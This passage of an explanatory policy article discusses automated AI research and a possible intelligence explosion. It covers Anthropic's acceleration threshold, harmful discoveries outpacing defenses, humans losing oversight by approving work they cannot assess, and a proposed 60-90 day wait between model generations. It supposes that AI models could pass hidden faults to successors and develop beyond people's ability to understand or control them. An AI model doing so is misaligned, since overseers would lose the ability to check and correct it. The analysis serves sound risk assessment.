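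Anthropic is preparing for the possibility. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

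### Dangerous discoveries and slow defenses

*When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes two views of automated AI research. Some observers expect it to make AI much more capable very quickly, while people lose their ability to understand and control AI. Others see it as just another software tool. The growth model shows where the danger would come from if progress accelerated, but it doesn't settle which view is right.

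Harmful discoveries might arrive faster than protection against them, because the two have different bottlenecks. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous virus takes 20 months to design, and a vaccine takes 10 months to design and 10 more to test on people. If AI makes all design work ten times as fast, the virus takes 2 months and the vaccine still takes 11. The slow experiments that skeptics cite as a limit on the speed of an explosion would then mostly delay protection.

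Defenders are in a better position against attackers where they can test their work by computer. A software company can use AI to find flaws in its own programs, fix them and check the fixes before attackers learn of the flaws. Even then, millions of users have to install the new version to be protected. Defenders may also get a head start if developers give them the strongest models first.

### Approving work that nobody can assess

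People could gradually lose control by approving work they don't understand. Once human review takes up most of a project's time, a company that shortens the review moves ahead of its competitors. Reviewers might keep approving new training methods long after they can no longer find mistakes in them.

Developers can automatically check whether a new AI model scores higher on a set of problems or costs less to run. They can't check in the same way whether it will behave well in situations that nobody has tested, and a model that helps to build its successor can pass on its own faults. If each generation had a 1 percent chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such fault in 50 generations would be about 39 percent. Those 50 generations might take decades in the early stage of an intelligence explosion, but only a year or two in the later stage.

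Machines could review other machines' work and would often do it better than people. But people would need a reason to trust the reviewers, and models from the same developer may overlook the same faults. A proof checker can't remove the need for that trust while nobody can state exactly what makes a model safe.

### Should developers wait between generations?

People from several leading AI companies have signed a joint statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, warning that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. The statement says society "may need the option to buy time" and adds that each company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone.

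Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that whenever a lab has a much stronger model, it should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one. He also wants outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

The 75-day wait would matter little now but a great deal later if generations become shorter. It would make a year-long generation about a fifth longer, but a month-long one three and a half times as long, allowing fewer than four generations a year. In the growth model, doubling times could then no longer keep shrinking unless each generation made a larger jump than the last.

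David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. A large company can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a small one. This is a reason to apply the rule only to the few labs with the strongest models, the labs it is meant for.

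Competition is a harder problem, because a country that imposed the wait would fall behind one that didn't. The gap would grow fastest in the later stage, when 75 days might be enough for several generations of models. The rule would need agreement between governments and some way to verify that a lab wasn't secretly using its newest model. Verification is difficult because the forbidden activity looks much like ordinary programming. The rule would also have to define "much stronger", and developers could split one large improvement into several small ones to stay below the threshold.

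Tadepalli's analysis instead favors limiting the chips that labs use for research. Governments could do this if much of the acceleration comes from computing power, and chips are easier to count than ideas. But regulators would have to keep tightening the limit, because it would become less effective as software became more efficient.

Others could object that 60 to 90 days is too short. In the example of the virus and the vaccine, that delay would cover less than a third of the time the defenders needed. A delay also makes a new model safer only if people learn something during it. Evaluators who can recognize a dangerous flaw may find it in 75 days, but if the model's work is already too advanced for them to evaluate, more time would help only if they also had better tools for checking it.
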